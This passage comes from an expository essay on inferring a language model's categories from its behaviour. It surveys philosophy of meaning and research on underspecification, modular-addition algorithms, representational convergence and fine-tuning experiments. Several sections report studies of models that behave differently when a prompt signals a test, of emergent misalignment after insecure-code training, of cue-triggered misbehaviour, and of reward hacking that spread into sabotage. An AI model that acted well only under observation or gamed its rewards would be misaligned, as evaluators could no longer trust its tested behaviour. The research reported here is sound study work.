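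Other measures of output difference do better. Nielsen and colleagues define one that compares log-probabilities, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a similar result for the raw scores before softmax. If two models' scores are close by its measure, their last layers must be close to linearly related. Anyone studying a model's last layer through its outputs should therefore look at the tokens it would almost never choose. Sampled text gives little information about these tokens, since one with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples.

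### Finite tests and signs of being tested

So far, we have assumed that the observer can try any text. Real evaluations use a limited number of prompts, and a model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states a theorem for this situation. In the paper, an "alignment hypothesis" is a full account of how a system would behave in every possible interaction, whatever objectives or rules produce that behaviour.

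The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions. Second, under some of the hypotheses considered, the system's behaviour depends on a signal correlated with testing, such as a standard safety notice at the top of the prompt. Third, at least two of the hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test but disagree somewhere outside it. No test confined to those interactions can therefore tell the two hypotheses apart.

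To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test transcript as the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the probabilities of the system's replies, averaged over the possible signals. By assumption, the replies have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so every transcript does too. Any score computed from the transcripts therefore has the same distribution under both, and more runs of the same test would not help tell them apart.

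The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not meant as a universal impossibility result. The proof would also work without any signal of testing, but the signal affects what evaluators can infer statistically. If they drew their prompts at random from ordinary use, a model that misbehaved on 1% of such prompts would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of behaving well on all 500 independent prompts. A finite test could then support a statistical claim about how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. This inference fails when the model can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, because the test is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour.

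Santos-Grueiro illustrated this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always marked the safe route in the test layouts, but appeared only half the time in the "deployment" layouts. One agent avoided lava everywhere. The other took the safe route when it saw plenty of guardrails and otherwise risked a shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%.

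Santos-Grueiro also shows that the less a model's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Let I be the information, in nats, that everything the model observes carries about whether it is in a test, when tests and ordinary use are equally common. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, and if the two settings are indistinguishable, there is no gap. Evaluators can therefore reduce the possible gap by making tests more like ordinary use, and they can try to measure how much information a given model picks up about whether it is being tested.

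To show that a language model can behave in this conditional way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. The model chose the intended label every time on new prompts with the original announcements, but only 15.9% of the time when the announcements were reworded, mostly because it then gave neither label. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, a trainer can plant differences in a model that no efficient test of its outputs would detect.

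### Labels that fit the same cases

Philosophers were arguing about what behaviour can determine long before there were language models. Three of their problems apply to labels fairly directly.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle concerns the future. Every emerald examined so far is green, and every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue if not. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they lead to opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's answer was that people rightly rely on "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions. One might add that there is no obvious reason for a language model's categories to include a date. That is a reason to reject most grue-like labels, but not "harmful, if this looks like a test". This label has the same structure as "grue", with a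 sign of testing in place of the date, and such a category could help a model that had learned to satisfy graders.

W. V. Quine's problem would remain even if someone could observe every case. A linguist studying an untranslated language hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so both translations fit the same occasions. Quine argued that asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because the linguist could adjust the translation of "the same as" to suit either reading.

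Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same responses. Examining the weights would then be no more help than reading the outputs in determining which language the model was using. Logic circuits have a similar ambiguity. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so it computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but "or" if 1 stands for "false".

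Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs have no meaning of their own, because only a speaker's intentions could select one interpretation and models lack the right intentions. They are replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, who think a model can inherit the reference of the words in its training text from people's past use of them. The dispute matters for theories of meaning but probably less for label match. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" agree on every input and every use the model makes of the category, a filter built on either label will do the same thing.

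Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is more troublesome. Suppose a mental symbol means whatever causes it, and both horses and cows on dark nights cause someone's symbol for horses. The symbol could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Its causes don't settle which. Similarly, a model that refuses the question about gutting a fish could be correctly applying the category "harmful or alarmingly worded" rather than misapplying the category "harmful".

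One well-known answer depends on how the symbol came to be used. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) explains Fred Dretske's version. Suppose some state in an animal's brain tends to occur when ripe fruit hangs overhead, and the animal learns to reach up when it occurs because reaching then brings food. On Dretske's account, the state represents fruit because it gained its role in controlling the animal's behaviour by indicating fruit. If the state occurs when a red balloon hangs overhead instead, the animal has mistaken the balloon for fruit.

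The answer works less well for a model trained on scores, because tracking raters' disapproval can bring as much reward as tracking harm, or more. The model's training history may therefore not single out the developer's label. Still, Grzankowski is fairly optimistic that experiments can narrow the options. Biologists have long asked whether a toad's prey-detecting state represents flies, moving shadows or nutritious things, and increasingly specific experiments have improved their answers.

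### Whether it matters how an answer is produced

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a further internal fact for such experiments to find. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs, reliably predicts what the system does, a view called interpretivism. In one of his examples, a programmer complains that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program's code amounts to an instruction to do this. The description is still good because it picks out a real pattern in how the program plays, which an opponent could exploit.

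Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should begin with a model's behaviour across many contexts, varying its instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it and the earlier conversation. They set aside whether language models have mental states. One of their reasons for starting with behaviour is that internal evidence often can't show which of several similar labels fits what a model represents. If a probe distinguishes true statements from false ones in some dataset, the model might be representing either truth or "widely believed by experts", which covers nearly the same statements.

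Another reason is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Both states guide action and must fit the person's other assumptions, but acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. Friedman and Duede would find out which of them a model has by changing the stakes and the evidence separately and watching what it does.

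They cite a precedent from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied the fish's nervous systems using electrical signals that covered the whole body. The researchers realised only when they watched the fish hunt that prey disturbs a small part of the field, and that signals covering the whole body come mainly from other fish communicating. When they applied narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they might otherwise have missed.

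Grzankowski takes the opposing view, that how a system produces its answers partly determines whether it understands anything. Grzankowski criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers took GPT-4's responses to difficult prompts as signs of general intelligence. Grzankowski argues that we can infer understanding when a child passes a psychological test because we already know that children's brains resemble adults', but that we have no such background knowledge about language models.

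Ned Block's "Blockhead" is an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It could converse as well as a person while understanding nothing. An interpretivist can reply that nobody could build it. With only ten sensible choices for each of a hundred tokens, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. On this view, any real machine that conversed this well would have to compute its replies by a method that needs less storage, so good conversation would still be strong evidence about what is inside. The argument seems right about lookup tables, but it leaves open which other method a model uses.

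Grzankowski offers a more practical case. Two models assess mortgage applications, and both reject every Hispanic American applicant. One represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other uses a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that by coincidence belongs to exactly the same people. Grzankowski would shut down both, but holds that only the model that uses ethnicity is implementing racism, and that a bank would want to know which one it had. Dennett's approach gives less reason to distinguish the models as long as the two properties coincide. In practice, some new applicants would probably have one property without the other, and then it would matter to everyone which property a model used.

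When a sentence describes John and Mary going shopping and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million weights, continues it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how it does this in 2022. By their account, some parts of the model detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. Grzankowski concludes that the model is not showing competence with the verb "give", because nothing in this procedure represents who is giving and who is receiving.

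An interpretivist would want to see more sentences before agreeing. Consider "After John and Mary went to the shops, a thief robbed John, so the shopkeeper gave a bottle of milk to". A procedure that rules out the repeated name gives "Mary", although "John" makes more sense. If GPT-2 Small chose "Mary", both sides could deny that it tracks who receives what, the interpretivist because the answer is wrong and Grzankowski because of how the model reached it. They would disagree about a model that got this sentence and thousands of others right by using more tricks with repeated names. The interpretivist would say that this model distinguishes givers from receivers, since that description predicts what it does, while Grzankowski would deny it however many sentences the model got right.

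Grzankowski's argument is stronger for someone deciding whether to trust the label "receiver", because a collection of tricks is likely to fail on some sentence that nobody has tried. But Friedman and Duede are right that the procedure alone would not have revealed which sentences to try. An explanation drawn from a model's internals may also have rivals that fit equally well.

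## Models that behave alike and differ inside

Proofs about possible models do not show whether ordinary training produces models that reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers can find out by training many networks on one task, keeping those that perform about equally well, and comparing what they learned.

### A hundred copies of BERT

An early comparison of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier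 that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose crude rules, such as answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%. On sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply that the manager saw them, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copies had only partly learned who did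 what to whom. The copies varied little on passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", where none scored above 4%.

HANS is a behavioural test, so black-box evidence was enough to find these differences once someone suspected the word-overlap rule and wrote sentences to test for it. The weights fit the same division. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did relatively well on word-overlap sentences and the copies that failed them have weights in separate "basins". Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights of one kind of copy into those of the other would produce models that perform worse along the way.

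In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from health records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They retrained a model while changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed, and then stress-tested the copies.

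Comparing retrained copies of a model helps to distinguish two causes of failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retrained copies would probably share the flaw. If retrained copies fail in different ways, the data probably did not determine which rule the model learned. Because copies can learn different rules, a label confirmed in one copy may be wrong for another trained by the same procedure.

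### Adding on a clock face

The BERT copies gave different answers once the sentences were hard enough, but the small transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) all reached perfect accuracy. Their task was modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. The networks used a circle of 59 numbers instead of 12.

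Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that both start by placing each number on a circle. On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The cosine and sine of each angle give the number's coordinates, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

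cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the point for 2. The network scores each possible answer by the dot product of that answer's point with the result. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and lower for the rest.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on. (The name comes from the slices around these lines.) It can do so with absolute values, which are easier for this kind of network to compute than products. In a simplified version that Zhong and colleagues work through, if the average is (x, y), the network computes

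α = |x| − |y| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (1.18 − 0.32) / 1.41 = 0.61

and gives the answer at angle C the score α cos C + β sin C. That is 0.69 for 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1, so this network also answers 2.

The sum 4 + 10 also comes to 2, but 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the clock face. Their average is the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero, while the clock algorithm still gives 2 a score of 1. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the pizza algorithm still gives weak scores for pairs that are nearly opposite. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues tested a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8% with only one circle and was 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles still got everything right.

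Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to identify the algorithm. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, and in a clock network it should not. They measured how little the score depended on distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also compared the effects of nudging each number's embedding. These effects should be similar if the network averages the inputs, but generally not if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 99.37% in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.

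The distance measure needs only the output scores. Somebody who saw those scores could have noticed the pattern that distinguished the two networks, which the answers alone could not reveal, but would still have had to work out what it meant. The pattern depended on the network's design, with weaker attention favouring the pizza algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description, and only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles.

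### One algorithm or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes how much the two algorithms differ. It treats both as versions of a more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. The paper compares the remaining differences to those between two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

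In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both downloaded networks, each group of neurons they examined just after attention traced out the same flat disc, which is the shape that averaging produces. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. One of the four designs, which kept the two inputs separate at first, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead, but flattening that torus in the right way gives the disc.

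*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distinction and applies the distance measure to its own networks. It warns that another common check, fitting an algorithm's formulas to a network's scores, is unreliable. Formulas designed for the clock algorithm explain 81% of the variation in the scores of an artificial pizza network, and pizza formulas do equally well on an artificial clock network. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for either algorithm unless researchers have also tested the other algorithm's formulas.

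Part of this dispute is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Two networks could both average points and combine several circles, yet differ in how much their scores depend on distance. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 is real however the algorithms are described. But the label "adds the angles" is a more specific claim about what happens inside, and it now looks doubtful, even though the researchers had every weight of a tiny network and understood its task completely. Labels for categories in a large language model therefore deserve at least as much suspicion.

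### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces an image, which is a complete record of its input-output behaviour. Each neuron's activations also form an image, so a researcher can see how the network builds up the picture.

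One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time. The site set no target. One line of pictures became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face, and eventually became a skull. Kumar and colleagues started a second network with the same layout from random weights and trained it by gradient descent (the usual training method) until it drew the same skull.

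The two networks draw skulls that look identical, but their internal patterns differ. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face don't match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight produced only meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these pictures to print, but they published the full set.

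Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with things that should be independent of them. Looking at single neurons and weights could miss a tidier structure that is visible along some combination of them, but the contrast remained when they also tried the main directions of variation in the activations and random directions in the weights.

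Someone who inferred from the picture that the network had a category for left–right symmetry would be right about the evolved network and wrong about the trained one. No test of the outputs could reveal the difference, since the picture already shows every output. If both networks were trained further to draw other faces, the evolved one could reuse its symmetry, while the trained one would probably have to learn each half again.

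### From small images to language models

These networks are very different from language models. A network that draws only one skull gains little from a general category for symmetry, whereas the same idea comes up in many contexts for a language model, which makes a reusable category more efficient. The evolved network also had an unusual history, since it grew from a smaller one under human selection. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if gradient descent had to produce trillions of skulls, and acknowledge that the pieces might then merge.

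Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals all three times. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate procedures for adding different kinds of thing. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but it could have had either one procedure for addition or several that all worked. Six attempts at two questions are also too few to rule out simpler explanations of GPT-3's errors.

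*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined activations inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers copied part of the model's activations while it processed "six months after August" and inserted them while it was working on an ordinary addition problem. The model then answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month. Copying in the other direction turned the result of an ordinary sum into a month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. These results suggest that the model uses ordinary addition for calendar questions and then converts the sum, for example from 14 to February. Addition therefore seems less fractured in Llama than Kumar and colleagues feared, at least across these tasks, but one shared procedure is weak evidence about less tidy concepts such as harm.

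*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026) showed that gradient descent need not produce such disorder, even in small networks. Sheppard and colleagues trained a network to draw a butterfly while training a second network to compress the first one's activations, and they rewarded the first for being easy to compress. The drawing looked almost the same as one from ordinary training, but the network's internal patterns matched the butterfly's symmetry much better. With the same method, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Tidier representations may help a network to generalise, although Sheppard and colleagues leave large language models for later work.

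### Do separately trained models converge?

The strongest evidence against widespread differences comes from large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that models come to share a common structure as they scale, even when they learn from different data. They found that more capable vision models resembled each other more, and that vision models increasingly resembled separately trained language models. Nielsen and colleagues cite Roeder's team, who similarly observed that models' representations come closer to differing only by a linear transformation as the models and their datasets grow.

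A common way to compare two models is representational similarity analysis. The researcher gives both models the same sentences and, within each model, measures how different the activations are for every pair of sentences. The researcher then checks whether the two models rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose the sentences are "A dog barked", "A puppy barked" and "Interest rates rose", and the differences are as follows:

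| Pair | Model A | Rank in A | Model B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and puppy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| dog and interest rates | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| puppy and interest rates | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The score is the rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the models rank the pairs identically. The method works even if the models have different numbers of activations, because it compares only the rankings.

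In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) applied this method to 16 language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The average score on ordinary web text was about 0.53. They then repeated the comparison using only pairs that at least one of the models placed close together, and the score fell to about 0.10 for the closest neighbours. The models were broadly alike in separating sentences about dogs from sentences about interest rates, but much less alike in how they arranged the sentences about dogs.

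Wu and Khosla also cite a study by Gröger and colleagues from earlier in 2026, which corrected for some biases in the usual measures. After the correction, more capable models no longer agreed much better on the overall arrangement, but they did agree better on which items were neighbours. The two results are compatible, since agreement about neighbours can be low and still rise with capability.

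Wu and Khosla altered some of the sentences given to one of the two models to find out what the similarity depends on. Scrambling the words lowered the similarity score from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44, so the models share more than a list of the words in each sentence. Adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping subject and object, as in changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, so a high score doesn't show that both models track who did what to whom. Some of the swapped sentences came from HANS, the test on which the BERT copies had differed. Even lists of invented words, which have no meaning, produced a score of 0.31.

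Similar geometry also doesn't show that a human label fits either model's categories, because the measure uses distances between sentences and no labels. Suppose two models group requests by alarming vocabulary, placing the question about gutting a fish near the request for a bomb and far from the polite letter that asks for passwords. They could have a similarity score of 1 even though the label "harmful request" would be wrong for both. Models that learn from much of the same text, and from raters with the same blind spots, might well converge on the same wrong category. The measure also doesn't test use, the second condition for a label to match.

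Convergence makes it more likely that large models share many broad distinctions, perhaps including some that people draw. But the labels that matter for safety often depend on fine distinctions, such as between killing a Python process and killing a person. If a model places requests about these two things close together, they fall in the range where Wu and Khosla found the least agreement. Someone who has confirmed a label in one model has some reason to expect it to fit a similar model, but would still have to test it there on pairs like these.

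## Experiments that infer categories from behaviour

Experimenters learn most about a model's categories from its behaviour when they state two candidate categories, work out what each predicts, and test the model on inputs where the predictions differ. For example, the question about gutting a fish separates harm from alarming vocabulary because it contains alarming words but asks for nothing harmful.

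Suppose a model with a harm category would answer 95% of safe questions containing alarming words, and a model with a vocabulary category would answer 30%. Each such question a model answers then multiplies the odds that it has the harm category rather than the vocabulary category by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Five answers multiply the odds by about 320, if the questions differ enough to count as separate evidence. If both models would answer 99% of questions about baking, an answer to one of those does not change the odds.

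The same five answers don't distinguish harm from what careful raters disapprove of. Such a test can give strong evidence against a rival category that someone has proposed, but it can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. This limitation is separate from the theorem about finite tests.

An experimenter can also vary the training instead of the test. They fine-tune copies of a model on data that differ in one respect, then compare how the copies answer unrelated questions. This requires permission to train the model, but the evidence is still the copies' outputs.

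### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of open questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts contained reminders of coding.

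If the model had learned only to write insecure code, its answers to such questions would not have changed. The change has more than one possible explanation. Insecure code might be associated with malicious hackers in the pretraining text, so that learning to write it also leads to other bad behaviour. Or the model might have learned something closer to "harm the person who asked for help".

Betley and colleagues used a control to test whether learning to write insecure code was enough to cause broad misalignment. They kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure programming. In another control, the model answered the original requests with secure code. Neither set produced broad misalignment. If learning to write insecure code were enough, the teaching set would have had the same effect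 as the original, because its answers were the same. Those answers harmed the original users but helped the ones who had asked for flawed code, so the effect depended on how the code related to the request.

The category also does not seem to be specific to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused more misalignment than insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The paper also links the effect to features inside the model. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) applied a similar control without training, by placing harmful answers in the prompt. The wording of the answers stayed the same, but the rate of misaligned replies depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as demonstrations or as a document.

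Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with a newer model, GPT-4.1. After training on the teaching set, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when each question came with a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the note, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching set gave only 0.3% with it. The request still matters, since the original and teaching sets had very different effects on ordinary questions. But GPT-4.1 seems to have learned some of the same misconduct from the teaching examples and tied it to the excuse, rather than simply treating the examples as innocent.

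The cue that triggers misaligned answers can have little to do with harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

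A more mundane explanation is that unusual training data damages a model's earlier safety training, whatever the data contains. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed text. When they scored one set of responses with different judge models and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

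A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has learned a harmful category. GPT-4o's 20% is higher, although rates from different models and judges are hard to compare. General damage also does not easily explain why the same code did so much less harm in the teaching set. The 7.1% for GPT-4.1 falls within the range that Gupta and colleagues found, but it is more credible because the secure-code copies scored near zero with the same judges.

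### Permission to cheat

Telling models that cheating was acceptable also changed what they learned from it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that made reward hacking possible, meaning the models could earn a high score without doing the task properly. The models then misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious actors. Dubiński and colleagues report that this wider misalignment fell by 75–90% when the training prompt described the hacking as acceptable. This technique, called inoculation prompting, worked even though the permission was absent from the later tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission interrupts the association.

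*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to hack, but models whose training prompts presented hacking as acceptable scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack. The paper also tested whether a belief that hacking is acceptable would have the same effect as the prompts. After training on invented documents, a model said that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour and defended this view under adversarial questioning and in debate. But the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. So a model's stated view of hacking can be a poor guide to what it will learn from hacking.

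Other results are less clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic study with open models. Misalignment was low on all but one of their tests, and the prompt that asked models to hack had the highest average rate of misalignment. They say the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and did not become egregiously misaligned.

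Dubiński and colleagues have evidence against the idea that inoculated models have a category for "permitted here", at least for one kind of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model its name, using a formatting request that had accompanied the 90 answers. With no system prompt (standing instructions at the top of a conversation), seven of ten trained copies called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. When they restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%.

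Many copies also called themselves Hitler when instructed "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Copies relying only on a category for permission would have done the opposite, so these copies were probably responding in part to the words that the two instructions share. But the copies varied widely, and a different inoculation instruction produced a much narrower trigger. The copies were also trained on ready-made answers, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both practices tend to weaken the triggers.

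### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Fine-tuning can also test whether a model has learned the regularities behind its predictions. A model that predicts where a planet will go next might compute the gravitational force on it, or it might continue the curve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) distinguish such possibilities by fine-tuning a model on small new tasks and seeing how it generalises. They call the method an inductive bias probe, but it examines only outputs, unlike the classifiers, also called probes, that read activations.

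The idea is easiest to see in their simplest case, a marker that starts at the first of five positions on a line. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled sequences and recorded how it labelled others. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. A model that tracks position should always give those two sequences the same label as each other. If φ(x) is the position after sequence x, and m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned model gives it, the two measures are

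R = P[m(x) = m(x′)], for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)], for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

averaged over the labellings. A model that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on R and fail on D, so the test needs both. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on such sequences always chose a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D.

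For the orbits, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

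Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and it returned a different formula for each of the other four samples. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the nearest known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the task was solvable and the search could find the right formula.

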